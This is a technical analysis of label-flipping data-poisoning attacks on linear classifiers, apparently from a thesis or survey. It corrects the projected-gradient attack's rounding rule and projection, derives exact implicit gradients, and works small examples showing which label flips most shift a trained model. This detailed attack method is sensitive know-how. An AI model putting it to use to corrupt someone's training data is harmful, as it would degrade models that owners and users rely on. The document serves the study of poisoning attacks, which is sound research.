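The rounding routine sorts the entries of $z$ from largest to smallest and flips labels in that order. The printed version continues for as long as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{\Gamma(j)}\le B ,$$

where $\Gamma(j)$ is the position of the $j$-th largest entry, and $j$ starts at 1 and goes up by one after each flip. This condition cannot be right. The term inside the sum does not depend on $i$, so the sum is simply $n$ times the $j$-th largest entry. If the largest entry is above $B/n$, the routine stops at once and flips nothing. Otherwise no entry is above $B/n$, and the routine runs off the end of the list after flipping every label. Zhao (2019), in *Advanced Attack and Defense Techniques in Machine Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis, prints the same condition.

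The routine probably comes from the ALFA algorithm of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, which has a similar loop where the sum covers only the $j$ largest entries. ALFA's condition would not work in PGA either. After the projection all the entries together add up to at most $B$, so the $j$ largest do too, and the routine would flip every label. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert explain in words that they flip the largest subset that meets the budget, and the later joint paper by Xiao and colleagues replaces the condition with a plain loop over the entries from first to $L$-th largest, where $L$ is the budget. PGA makes sense if its routine likewise flips the labels with the $B$ largest entries. Zhao and colleagues report attacks with a stated number of flips, so their code presumably enforced the count. A sensible version should also leave unflipped any label whose entry is exactly zero, because the attacker need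 not use the whole budget.

Under this rule only the ranking of the entries matters, so a label with $z_i=0.1$ gets flipped if fewer than $B$ entries are larger. Rounding each entry to the nearer of 0 and 1 would often flip nothing. For example, suppose there are 5,000 labels, the budget is 50, and $z$ starts with uniformly random entries, which add up to about 2,500. If we ignore the gradient, the first projection lowers all of them by about 0.86 and sets the negative ones to zero. About 700 stay positive, and the largest is about 0.14.

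A uniformly random $z$ also ranks the labels in random order, so each run of PGA begins with $B$ random flips.

As long as the same entries of $z$ rank above the cut-off, the labels, the trained model and the gradient do not change. Suppose the entry for a flipped label is 0.6 larger than the entry for an unflipped one, the gradient is 0.1 larger for the unflipped one, and $\eta=0.5$. Unless one of the entries reaches 0 or 1, the gap shrinks by 0.05 per iteration, and the two entries become equal after 12 iterations. The cosine does not change during these iterations, so a convergence test that compared successive cosines or successive sets of labels would stop the method too early. Zhao and colleagues do not specify their test, but comparing successive values of $z$ would be safer.

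### Projecting onto the budget

After the gradient step, some entries of $z$ may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and their sum may exceed $B$. Zhao and colleagues first clip every entry to that range, then project the result onto an $\ell_1$ ball, the set of vectors whose entries have absolute values summing to at most a given radius. If the clipped entries sum to more than the radius, the projection subtracts the same number from all of them and sets any negative results to zero.

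They describe this ball as having "diameter $B$", but they must mean the radius, because they add that the projection ensures $\sum_i z_i\le B$. A diameter of $B$ would make the radius $B/2$ and rule out half the budget. Li and colleagues use "diameter" in the same loose way, for a ball "of diameter $\Lambda$" that contains all ratings from $-\Lambda$ to $\Lambda$.

The two stages always produce an allowed $z$, but it may not be the one nearest the original. Take $z=(1.5, 0.9, 0.2)$ and $B=1$. Clipping gives $(1, 0.9, 0.2)$, and subtracting 0.45 from each entry and setting negative entries to zero gives $(0.55, 0.45, 0)$. This is 1.07 from the original, while the nearest allowed point, $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$, is 1.01 away. Repeating the stages does not change the result, because it already satisfies both constraints.

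In this example the first label has the largest entry either way, so the attack is the same for now. But the two-stage method cuts the first entry's lead over the second from 0.6 to 0.1, and with more extreme values the lead disappears. For example, the two stages turn $(3, 2, 1.5)$ into $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, so the choice of flip depends on how the sorting routine breaks ties. The nearest allowed point is $(1,0,0)$.

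The two-stage projection can move PGA away from the best solution. Suppose the gradient is $(1, 0.9, 0)$ everywhere and $B=1$, so that the best allowed point is $(1,0,0)$. A step of size 1 from there leads to $(2, 0.9, 0)$. An exact projection would return the method to $(1,0,0)$, the nearest allowed point. The two stages give $(0.55, 0.45, 0)$, and from the next step onwards the method stays at $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. With a step size of $\eta=0.1$, it settles at $(0.91, 0.09, 0)$, which still rounds to the right flip. So the error matters less when the steps are small, and it disappears when no entry exceeds 1 before the projection. Zhao and colleagues do not report their step size. Mei and Zhu used steps that shrank over time, $0.5/t$ for an SVM and $1/t$ for logistic regression at iteration $t$.

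An exact projection is hardly more complicated. Let $a$ be the vector after the gradient step. Xu and colleagues prove that the nearest allowed point has the entries

$$z_i=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,a_i-\mu)\big),$$

with the same number $\mu\ge0$ for every $i$. If clipping alone meets the budget, $\mu$ is zero. Otherwise $\mu$ is the number that makes the entries add up to exactly $B$. The proof treats $\mu$ as a price on each unit of budget and minimises

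$$\tfrac12\sum_i(z_i-a_i)^2+\mu\sum_i z_i\qquad\text{with } 0\le z_i\le1 .$$

Each entry appears in its own term, which is smallest when the entry equals $a_i-\mu$, or the nearer end of the range if $a_i-\mu$ falls outside it. Raising $\mu$ until the total drops to $B$ gives the answer. The exact method therefore subtracts before clipping, whereas Zhao and colleagues clip at 1 before subtracting.

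The only unknown left is $\mu$. The total never rises as $\mu$ increases, so Xu and colleagues find $\mu$ by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. For $(1.5, 0.9, 0.2)$, their starting interval runs from −0.8 to 1.5, and 22 halvings locate $\mu$ to within a millionth.

Newton's method usually needs fewer steps. Ang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Projection onto the Capped Simplex with Applications to Sparse Regression*, use the fact that a small increase in $\mu$ lowers only the entries strictly between 0 and 1. Each update divides the excess over the budget by the number of such entries and adds the result to $\mu$. In the example, $\mu=0$ gives the clipped entries $(1, 0.9, 0.2)$, which exceed the budget by 1.1. Two of them are strictly between 0 and 1, so $\mu$ becomes 0.55. The entries are then $(0.95, 0.35, 0)$, with an excess of 0.3 and again two entries strictly between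 0 and 1, so $\mu$ becomes 0.7. This gives $(0.8, 0.2, 0)$, which meets the budget exactly, so the search ends. Ang and colleagues found that the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of entries, as long as the entries were not extremely large.

Wang and Lu (2015), in *Projection onto the capped simplex*, solve the version in which the entries must sum to exactly $B$. They sort the entries and test how many should be 0 and how many should be 1, which gives an exact answer after a limited number of tests. Their C++ program took 0.021 seconds for 5,000 entries and 8.78 seconds for 100,000. They also suggest alternating between the cap and the budget, but the example above shows that this can stop at the wrong point. Dykstra's algorithm, a variant that carries a correction from each round to the next, does converge to the nearest point.

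### One iteration by hand

In this example, a least-squares learner has two training points, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both labelled +1. The target is $w^*=(1,-1)$, the budget is one flip and $\eta=0.5$. The dual system is the one Zhao and colleagues print, with $C^{-1}=1$, so $(Q+I)\alpha=\mathbf 1$. Because the two points are at right angles, $Q$ is the identity matrix and both dual coefficients equal $\tfrac12$, whatever the labels are. The trained model is $w=\tfrac12(y'_1,y'_2)$. The approximate middle factor causes no error here because the coefficients never change.

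Start from $z=(0,0)$ with the clean labels. The model is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which is at right angles to the target. Its squared length is $\tfrac12$ and $w\cdot w^*=0$, so the first factor is

$$\nabla_wU=\frac{\tfrac12\,(1,-1)}{\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt2}\cdot\sqrt2}=(1,-1).$$

Multiplying each entry by $-2y_i\alpha_i=-1$ gives a gradient of $(-1,1)$ for $z$. The step gives $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which is clipped to $(0, 0.5)$ and is then within the budget. PGA flips the second label and retrains. The new model is $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, which points in the direction of the target.

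The table compares this start with $z=(0.4, 0.3)$, which is also within the budget.

| | Start at $(0,0)$ | Start at $(0.4,0.3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Labels after rounding | $(1,1)$ | $(-1,1)$ |
| Trained model | $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ | $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ |
| Cosine with the target | 0 | −1 |
| Gradient with respect to $w$ | $(1,-1)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Gradient with respect to $z$ | $(-1,1)$ | $(0,0)$ |
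| $z$ after the step and projection | $(0,0.5)$ | $(0.4,0.3)$ |
| New labels | $(1,-1)$ | $(-1,1)$ |
| New cosine | 1 | −1 |

From the second start, rounding flips the first label, and the model points directly away from the target. The cosine is then at its minimum, where its gradient is zero, so $z$ never moves, even though flipping the other label instead would give a perfect result.

With a random start, the result in this small example depends on whether the first or second entry starts larger, not on the gradient, and the two cases are equally likely. If the second is larger, rounding solves the problem before PGA computes any gradient. If the first is larger, PGA returns the worst possible attack. Running PGA from several random starts and keeping the best result makes that failure unlikely here.

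### Why availability attacks need a random start

With only two training points, the model can easily end up exactly opposite the target. This is very unlikely to happen by chance on a larger dataset, but in an availability attack it always happens at the clean labels.

The target in that case is exactly $-w_0$, where $w_0$ is the clean model, because reversing every label reverses the trained weights. Putting $w=w_0$ and $w^*=-w_0$ into the numerator of the first factor gives

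$$\|w_0\|^2(-w_0)-(-\|w_0\|^2)\,w_0=0 .$$

The chain rule multiplies the other factors by this zero, so the whole gradient is zero even if the middle factor is exact. Changing the step size does not help either. In the two-point example with the target changed to $-w_0$, a solver that starts from the clean labels stays at a cosine of −1, although flipping either label would raise it to 0.

At the clean model, rotations in all directions raise the cosine equally, so the gradient has no direction to prefer. Random flips break the tie. Suppose they rotate the model by an angle $\theta$, towards some direction $u$ at right angles to $w_0$. Then

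$$\nabla_wU=\frac{\sin\theta}{\|w\|}\left(\cos\theta\;u-\sin\theta\,\frac{w_0}{\|w_0\|}\right).$$

The vector in brackets has length 1 and points in the direction the model has just turned, further away from $w_0$. The gradient therefore tends to continue the rotation that the random flips began, so different starts can lead to quite different attacks.

The factor $\sin\theta$ also makes the gradient weak at first. If the random flips turn the model by only one degree, as they might when the budget is a small share of the data, the gradient is about 1/57 as long as it would be at a right angle with the same $\|w\|$. In the example with 5,000 labels, the flipped entries start at about 0.13 to 0.14, and many of the others start at zero. With such a weak gradient, it may take many steps to lift an entry from zero into the top 50. If the method stops before then, its output will be close to the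 random flips it started from.

Xiao and colleagues start alfa-cr from the clean labels, which causes a milder form of the same problem. Their objective is the clean training objective, which the clean model minimises, so with a smooth loss the gradient would again be zero. The kinks in the hinge loss can make it nonzero, and alfa-cr flips one more label at regular intervals whatever the gradient is.

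An availability attacker could also choose an objective with a nonzero gradient at the clean labels. One candidate is the loss on the clean data without the regulariser. If the loss is smooth, its gradient and the regulariser's gradient sum to zero at the clean model $w_0$. The regulariser's gradient there is $w_0$, so the loss gradient is $-w_0$, which is zero only if $w_0 = 0$.

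## The gradient through training and its approximation

The chain rule in PGA has one difficult factor, which is the change in the trained weights when a label changes. Zhao and colleagues approximate it by $\alpha_ix_i$, whereas the full product rule is

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial y'_i}=\alpha_i x_i+\sum_{j}\frac{\partial\alpha_j}{\partial y'_i}\,y'_jx_j .$$

The fixed-coefficient gradient leaves out the sum.

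In terms of the flip variable, the approximation is $\partial w/\partial z_i\approx-2y_i\alpha_ix_i$. A point with its original label contributes $\alpha_iy_ix_i$ to $w$, and the approximation replaces this contribution with its negative. It therefore measures how much the model relies on the point with its current label, but the effect of a flip also depends on how strongly the point would affect the model with the other label.

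Mei and Zhu's SVM attack, which changes inputs but not labels, already uses this shortcut. They hold the coefficients fixed when they differentiate, and remark that modifying a point affects $w$ only if the point incurs hinge loss. Holding them fixed is reasonable for a small change to an input, but a label flip is a large change. For logistic regression, they instead differentiate the learner's optimality condition, which gives the exact gradient.

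### The implicit gradient for a smooth loss

To differentiate with respect to $z_i$, we need to define a fractional flip. The mixture used earlier for the learner's training loss does this by giving a share $z_i$ of the point's weight to a copy with the opposite label. Koh and Liang (2017) use the same device in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. They move a little weight from a training example to an altered copy, and note that this works even for discrete changes such as new labels.

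Let $m_j=y_j\,w\cdot x_j$ be the margin on the original label. The trained $w$ makes the gradient of the training objective zero:

$$w+C\sum_{j}\big[(1-z_j)L'(m_j)-z_jL'(-m_j)\big]\,y_jx_j=0 .$$

This equation holds for every $z$, so the derivative of its left side with respect to $z_i$ must also be zero. Changing $z_i$ affects the left side directly, through the $i$-th bracket, and indirectly, through $w$. The indirect effect is $\partial w/\partial z_i$ multiplied by the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective. Setting the total to zero gives

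$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial z_i}=C\,\big[L'(m_i)+L'(-m_i)\big]\,H^{-1}y_ix_i ,$$

$$H=I+C\sum_{j}\big[(1-z_j)L''(m_j)+z_jL''(-m_j)\big]\,x_jx_j^{\top}.$$

This is called the implicit gradient because it comes from an equation that $w$ satisfies rather than from a formula for $w$. The inverse always exists because the objective's strong convexity keeps every eigenvalue of $H$ at 1 or above. Moreira Costa and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for logistic regression.

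The attacker doesn't need a separate linear system for each label. Solving $Hq=\nabla_wU$ once for the vector $q$ gives every entry of the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial z_i}=C\,\big[L'(m_i)+L'(-m_i)\big]\,y_i\,x_i\cdot q .$$

The method is older than label-flipping attacks. Bertrand, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Differentiation for Fast Hyperparameter Selection in Non-Smooth Convex Learning*, use it to tune a learner's regularisation constant and credit the formula for smooth losses to Bengio (2000).

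For the logistic loss, $L'(m)+L'(-m)=-1$ at every margin, so

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial z_i}=-C\,H^{-1}y_ix_i .$$

*DIVINE* (2021), a paper on choosing varied and influential training examples, derives the same expression for a single flipped label. The expression also follows from Yang and colleagues' theorem on preference data, since a flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed vector and $H^{-1}$ converts that shift into a change in the weights. For the squared loss, the two slopes sum to −4.

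In the same notation, an unflipped point has $\alpha_i=-C\,L'(m_i)$, so the fixed-coefficient gradient is $2C\,L'(m_i)\,y_ix_i$. This approximation replaces the slope at the flipped margin, $L'(-m_i)$, in the exact expression with a second copy of the slope at the current margin, and it omits $H^{-1}$.

The error in the slope is largest for points that the model classifies confidently. In logistic regression the exact factor is −1 for every point, but the approximation gives about −0.013 for a point with margin 5 and −1.99 for a point with margin −5. The approximation therefore favours flipping the labels of points that the model already misclassifies.

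Koh and Liang show that leaving out $H^{-1}$ can make harmful training points look helpful. They trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and estimated how removing each training image would change the loss on one test image of a 7. Pixel values are never negative, so the inner product of two images can't be negative either. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 therefore seemed to help the model recognise the test image, and every training 1 seemed to harm it. With $H^{-1}$, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful.

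The version without $H^{-1}$ is the fixed-coefficient gradient up to a constant. To first order, flipping a label in logistic regression moves $w$ in the same direction as removing the point, but $1+e^{m_i}$ times as far. So the fixed-coefficient gradient has the wrong sign for those harmful 7s. An attacker using it would expect flipping the 7s' labels to raise the loss on the test image, but to first order the flips lower that loss.

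### A small example in which the approximation chooses wrongly

Suppose a least-squares learner has one weight, no bias and two training points, $x=1$ and $x=2$, both labelled +1. The attacker may flip one label and wants $w$ to be as low as possible. (The cosine is no use with a single weight, because it is just the sign of $w$ times the sign of the target.) With the dual system that Zhao and colleagues print and $C^{-1}=1$,

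$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&5\end{pmatrix}\alpha=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{so}\quad \alpha=(0.5,\,0)\quad\text{and}\quad w=0.5 .$$

The model fits the second point exactly, since $0.5\times2=1$, so that point's coefficient is zero. The fixed-coefficient slopes $\alpha_ix_i$ are 0.5 for the first label and 0 for the second, so an attacker who used them to choose a label would flip the first.

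This learner's weight has an explicit formula, $w=(y'_1+2y'_2)/6$. Its exact slopes in $y'_1$ and $y'_2$ are 1/6 and 2/6, so the second label has twice the effect of the first. Flipping only the first label gives $w=1/6$, and flipping only the second gives $w=-1/6$.

PGA avoids this particular problem because it starts with a random flip and never computes the gradient at the clean labels. If it starts by flipping the first label, retraining gives $\alpha=(7/6,\,2/3)$ and approximate slopes of 7/6 and 4/3. The second entry of $z$ then rises faster than the first and eventually overtakes it. With $z=(0.6,0.4)$ and a step size of 0.1, this takes six or seven iterations.

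Adding a third training point, also at $x=1$ and labelled +1, can make PGA settle on a worse flip. The exact formula becomes $w=(y'_1+2y'_2+y'_3)/7$, and the best flip is still the label of $x=2$, which lowers $w$ from 4/7 to 0. If PGA starts by flipping the label of a point at $x=1$, then $w=2/7$, and the approximate slopes are 9/7 for the flipped label, 6/7 for the label of $x=2$ and 5/7 for the remaining label. The entry for the flipped label rises fastest, so with small steps PGA keeps that flip. PGA therefore finds the worse attack from two of the three possible starting flips. The exact gradient would raise the entry for $x=2$ twice as fast as the others from any start.

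Weaker regularisation makes the approximation worse. The table shows this for the earlier two-point example as $C$ varies, with the same convention for the weight of the loss. Each cell gives the slopes for the first and second labels.

| $C$ | Exact slopes | Fixed-coefficient slopes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.067, 0.133 | 0.08, 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.167, 0.333 | 0.5, 0 |
| 100 | 0.200, 0.399 | 40.1, −39.5 |

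At $C=0.1$ the approximation ranks the two labels correctly and is off by at most 20%. At $C=100$ its slopes are roughly 100 to 200 times too large, and the second slope has the wrong sign. The coefficients $\alpha_i$ are proportional to $C$ times the learner's errors. One weight cannot fit both points, so these errors do not vanish as $C$ grows, and the coefficients become large. The terms $\alpha_iy'_ix_i$ must still add up to $w$, about 0.6, so they nearly cancel.

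### When the approximation is exact

The approximation predicts the effect of a whole flip exactly if the coefficients are the same before and after it. SVMs with a small enough $C$ have this property, because every coefficient equals $C$ whatever the labels are.

The coefficients also stay the same when the training points are orthogonal, as in the worked iteration of PGA, because a flip changes only off-diagonal entries of $Q$, and these are all zero. An RBF kernel with a large $\gamma$ nearly meets this condition, since the kernel value of any two distinct points is close to zero. However, each flip then changes predictions only very near the flipped point, which limits the attack. A penalised bias breaks the orthogonality condition because it adds 1 to every kernel value.

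### Two meanings of a half-flipped label

The exact gradients so far treat a half-flipped label as an equal mixture of two losses. The notation of Zhao and colleagues suggests instead that the label itself shrinks towards zero, so that the loss uses the fractional label $y'_i=y_i(1-2z_i)$. Both interpretations give the same learner at $z_i=0$ and $z_i=1$, but the learner changes differently between those values.

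The table shows the trained weight in the two-point example, with $C=1$, as the attacker gradually flips the second label.

| Share flipped, $z_2$ | Label $y'_2$ | $w$ with mixed losses | $w$ with a shrunk label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ¼ | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| ½ | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| ¾ | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

The weight $w$ falls steadily with mixed losses but rises at first with a shrunk label, because the loss $(1-y'_2\,w x_2)^2$ is still smallest when $y'_2\,wx_2$ equals 1, and a smaller label then requires a larger weight. The exact slopes with a shrunk label are 0 and −1/3, which suggest that flipping the second label would raise $w$, but the flip actually lowers $w$ by 2/3.

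So the exact derivative of an unsuitable relaxation can be as misleading as an approximate one. For squared loss, the attacker can also write the loss as $(y'_i-f(x_i))^2$ and treat the label as a real-valued target. This version equals the mixture up to a constant that does not affect training, so it gives the slopes 1/6 and 2/6.

PGA trains only on whole labels, so the choice of meaning affects only its gradient. Xiao and colleagues use both meanings, mixing the two losses in their ALFA heuristic and shrinking the labels in alfa-cr.

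### The implicit gradient of an SVM

The hinge loss has no second derivative at its kink, so the Hessian formula does not apply directly. Xiao and colleagues instead sort the training points by their margins on the contaminated labels. Reserve points have a margin above 1, margin points a margin of exactly 1, and error points a margin below 1.

They then assume that the change in a label is too small to move any point from one set to another. The coefficients of the reserve and error points therefore stay at 0 and $C$, while the coefficients of the margin points and the bias must adjust to keep the margins of those points equal to 1.

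Let $S$ be the set of margin points. Differentiating $y'_sf(x_s)=1$ for each of them with respect to the label $y'_i$ gives

$$\sum_{j\in S}Q_{sj}\frac{\partial\alpha_j}{\partial y'_i}+y'_s\frac{\partial b}{\partial y'_i}=-y'_s\,\alpha_i\,K_{si}-\delta_{si}\,f(x_s)\qquad\text{for every } s\in S,$$

where $\delta_{si}$ is 1 if $s=i$ and 0 otherwise. The SVM here has an unpenalised bias, so its coefficients must also satisfy $\sum_j\alpha_jy'_j=0$, which adds the equation

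$$\sum_{j\in S}y'_j\frac{\partial\alpha_j}{\partial y'_i}=-\alpha_i .$$

The system has one unknown for each margin point and one for the bias, however many training points there are.

Bertrand and colleagues treat the SVM's dual as a smooth problem with each coefficient clipped to the range from 0 to $C$, and reach the same conclusion about which coefficients respond. The clipping function has slope 1 inside the range and slope 0 outside it, so only coefficients strictly between the limits can change. If a margin point's coefficient is exactly 0 or $C$, the response may differ depending on whether the label increases or decreases, and then no derivative exists.

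The assumption about the three sets holds only for small changes. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the sets will change during the attack, so they update the SVM after every gradient step.

For a reserve point, $\alpha_i=0$ and the point is not in $S$, so the right-hand sides of all the equations are zero. The implicit gradient is therefore zero, like the fixed-coefficient one. A zero gradient is correct for a small label change. If a point has margin 3, shrinking its label from 1 to 0.9 leaves the margin at 2.7, which is still above 1, so the model does not change. But a full flip makes the margin −3, which is below 1, so the same reasoning does not apply.

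A label with zero gradient can be the best one to flip. For example, suppose an SVM without a bias has $C=0.5$ and training points at $x=1$ and $x=3$, both labelled +1. The trained weight is 0.5, so the second point has margin 1.5 and a coefficient of 0, and its label has zero gradient. Flipping that label lowers the weight to −1/3, while flipping the first lowers it only to 1/3.

The alfa-tilt attack of Xiao and colleagues favours reserve points, although the gradient in the same paper ignores them. The attack ranks labels by $\alpha_i/C$ minus a small multiple of the point's score and a random term, and flips the lowest-ranked first. They reason that a reliably classified point is likely to become a margin or error point once its label is wrong, which moves the boundary towards it.

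With mixed losses, reserve points do get a gradient, because a flipped copy of a reserve point is an error point and affects the model as soon as it has any weight. The table compares $\partial w/\partial z_i$ at the clean labels under the three rules. Its entries are derived for an SVM without an unpenalised bias, whose margin points all have coefficients strictly between 0 and $C$. $Px_i$ is the component of $x_i$ orthogonal to the inputs of all the margin points.

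| Point | Fixed coefficients | Exact, shrunk label | Exact, mixed losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | 0 | 0 | $-C\,y_iPx_i$ |
| Margin | $-2\alpha_iy_ix_i$ | Moves the point's score the wrong way | 0 |
| Error, margin above −1 | $-2C\,y_ix_i$ | $-2C\,y_iPx_i$ | $-2C\,y_iPx_i$ |
| Error, margin below −1 | $-2C\,y_ix_i$ | $-2C\,y_iPx_i$ | $-C\,y_iPx_i$ |

In the example with $C=0.5$ there are no margin points, so $Px_i=x_i$. The mixed-loss slopes are −1 for the first label and −1.5 for the second. Both overestimate the size of the actual changes, −0.17 and −0.83, but they rank the labels correctly.

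No column is reliable for every kind of point. With a single training point, $x=1$ with label +1, and $C=4$, the trained weight is 1 and the coefficient is 1, so the point is a margin point. Flipping the label changes the weight to −1.

The fixed-coefficient slope is −2, which is exact. With a shrunk label, the weight must grow to keep $y'w=1$, so the slope is +2. With mixed losses, the slope is 0 because the original copy has enough spare weight to offset the flipped one until $z$ passes 3/8. If the inputs of the margin points span the whole space, $Px_i$ is zero for every point, and the mixed-loss gradient vanishes.

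Koh and Liang tried a simpler way to handle the kink, again with 1s and 7s. They set the derivatives at the hinge to zero, so the Hessian contained only the regulariser. For error points, the resulting gradient is the fixed-coefficient gradient up to a constant. This approximation considerably overestimated the effect of removing training points because it left out how the margin points would adjust.

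They then replaced the hinge, for this calculation only, with the smooth curve

$$t\log\!\left(1+e^{(1-m)/t}\right),$$

which approaches the hinge as $t$ shrinks. With $t=0.001$, the predicted changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes after actually retraining the original SVM, and with $t=0.1$ the correlation was still 0.91. The experiment covered the 100 most influential points, which it removed one at a time, and did not include flips. The smoothed loss should suit flips too, since it combines the implicit formula with mixed losses and so gives reserve points a gradient.

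### From a slope to a whole flip

Even with a smooth loss and a suitable relaxation, the implicit gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in $z$, whereas an attacker flips whole labels. This difference can matter for logistic regression, but not for squared loss, where the weights are affine in $z$.

Koh and Liang had not tested their formula on label changes. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) did so in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, using regularised logistic regression on loan records and four collections of text. For each test point, they estimated how much every possible flip would change the predicted probability. They then built a set of flips, adding those with the largest estimated effects until the total was enough to change the predicted class. When they retrained the model with those labels flipped, the prediction changed for 51% of the sets on student essays,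 the lowest rate, and 87% on hate speech, the highest. This test is demanding because each set contains just enough flips to succeed according to the estimate, so a slight overestimate makes it fail.

On the film reviews they also ranked labels by the inner product of the training and test gradients, without $H^{-1}$. For logistic regression this is again the fixed-coefficient gradient up to a constant. Averaged over 100 test points, flipping the labels ranked highest by the implicit estimate changed the predicted probabilities more than flipping those ranked highest by the inner product. This is the most direct evidence that the exact gradient finds better flips, although it comes from one dataset and attacks on single predictions.

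The gap between the slope and the actual change depends on regularisation. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) studied the removal of training points from logistic regression on several datasets, including one of dog and fish images with 2,048 features and 1,800 examples. The implicit estimate typically understated the effect of removing a group of points, mainly because it ignores that removing a point also removes its term from the Hessian. On the dog and fish images, the estimate became accurate only under strong regularisation. Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for the missing Hessian terms by rescaling each point's estimated effect.

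Flips do not have this particular problem. The logistic loss has the same curvature at $m$ and $-m$, so flipping a label while $w$ is fixed leaves the Hessian unchanged and no rescaling is needed. But the curvature changes once $w$ moves, and with weak regularisation $w$ moves far. The table shows this for logistic regression on one training point, $x=1$ with label +1.

| $C$ | Implicit estimate of the change in $w$ | Actual change in $w$ |
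|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.098 | −0.098 |
| 10 | −4.23 | −3.27 |
| 100 | −23.5 | −6.72 |

Here the estimate overstates the effect of a flip, whereas Rubinstein and Hopkins found that it usually understates the effect of a removal. The fixed-coefficient gradient equals the actual change in every row, because the only training point has the same coefficient under either label.

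## Convergence and cost of the gradient method

Zhao and colleagues run PGA until it converges or reaches its iteration limit, but they do not prove that it converges. A better gradient would not by itself make PGA converge. They also describe its attacks as near-optimal without bounding their distance from the optimum.

Rounding is the main obstacle to proving convergence. Because PGA trains only on whole labels, a small change in $z$ usually doesn't change the cosine, and a larger one makes it jump. The slope of such a function is zero wherever it exists, so PGA uses the slope of a smoother function that it never evaluates. Standard convergence proofs require that a sufficiently small step along the gradient raise the objective, but a step along this substitute gradient may not raise it.

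PGA never converges in the following example. The training points are again $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both labelled +1, with the least-squares learner $w=\tfrac12(y'_1,y'_2)$ and a budget of one flip, but the target is now $(0.2,1)$. A label stays unflipped while its entry in $z$ is zero. At the clean labels the cosine is 0.83 and the gradient for $z$ is $(0.55,-0.55)$, so the next step raises $z_1$ above zero and flips the first label. The cosine falls to 0.55 and the gradient becomes $(-0.83,-0.83)$, which returns $z_1$ to zero and restores the clean labels. This cycle repeats forever for any step size.

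The fixed-coefficient gradient is exact here because the two points are orthogonal, so the rounding alone causes the cycle. Unless PGA keeps the best labels it has found, it returns a cosine of 0.83 or 0.55, depending on whether its iteration limit is odd or even.

### A version with a guarantee

A gradient method does have a guarantee if it trains on fractional flips and rounds only at the end. Pedregosa (2016) proved a suitable theorem in *Hyperparameter optimization with approximate gradient* for a different problem, choosing a learner's regularisation constants. Like $z$, those constants are continuous variables that affect an objective through training. Each step of Pedregosa's method approximately trains the model, approximately solves the linear system for the implicit gradient, uses the result to update the constants and projects them back onto the allowed set.

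The theorem has three conditions on the problem:

- The attacker's objective has a gradient that does not change too abruptly, and the same is true of the second derivatives of the training objective.
- The Hessian of the training objective is invertible at the trained model.
- The allowed set is convex, closed and bounded.

Logistic regression with mixed losses meets all three conditions if the attacker maximises, for example, the logistic loss on clean data. The regulariser keeps the Hessian invertible, and the relaxed budget set has the required shape.

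The error $\varepsilon_k$ allowed at step $k$, both in the trained weights and in the solution of the linear system, must also shrink fast enough that the sum $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\dots$ is finite. This holds for $\varepsilon_k = 1/k^2$ but not for a constant error or $\varepsilon_k = 1/k$. With a step size of $1/L$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient of the attacker's objective can change, the method then approaches a stationary point.

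Without constraints, a stationary point is one where the gradient is zero. With constraints, it is a point from which no allowed direction leads uphill to first order. If $F(z)$ is the attacker's objective after training, the condition is

$$\nabla F(z)\cdot(a-z)\le 0\qquad\text{for every allowed } a .$$

For the budget set, this means that there is a threshold $\mu\ge0$ on the slopes. Labels with a slope above $\mu$ are fully flipped, those with a slope below $\mu$ are unflipped, and only those with a slope of exactly $\mu$ can be partially flipped. If some of the budget is left over, $\mu$ is zero.

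An attacker cannot directly measure the training error, which is the distance between the solver's weights and the exact ones. As Bertrand and colleagues point out, most solvers stop at a given duality gap, an upper limit on how far the training objective is above its minimum, and do not report this distance. The regulariser $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ makes the objective strongly convex, so a gap of $g$ puts the weights within $\sqrt{2g}$ of the exact ones. To guarantee an error of at most $1/k^2$ at step $k=100$, the solver therefore needs a gap of $5\times10^{-9}$.

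The constant $L$ is usually unknown too. In the experiments, Pedregosa adjusts the step size during the run, but gives no proof for that version. *An adaptively inexact first-order method for bilevel optimization* (2023) instead computes a bound on the gradient's error during the run and uses it to choose the step size and how accurately to solve the training problem.

### How many steps it takes

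With exact gradients, a short argument gives the rate. Let $G$ be the distance moved in one projected step, multiplied by $L$. When no constraint interferes, $G$ is just the length of the gradient. Each step raises the objective by at least $G^2/(2L)$, so if the objective can rise by at most $\Delta$ in total, some step among the first

$$T=\frac{2L\Delta}{\varepsilon^2}$$

has $G\le\varepsilon$. For $L=10$ and $\Delta=2$, reaching $\varepsilon=0.1$ takes at most 4,000 steps, and reaching 0.01 takes at most 400,000. These are worst-case figures.

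Approximate training need not change the order of this rate. Ghadimi and Wang (2018), in *Approximation Methods for Bilevel Programming*, proved that the error in the implicit gradient is at most a constant times the distance between the approximate and exact trained models. When the upper level has no constraints, their method finds a point with a gradient of length $\varepsilon$ in about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ upper-level steps. The training inside those steps takes about $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ gradient evaluations in total.

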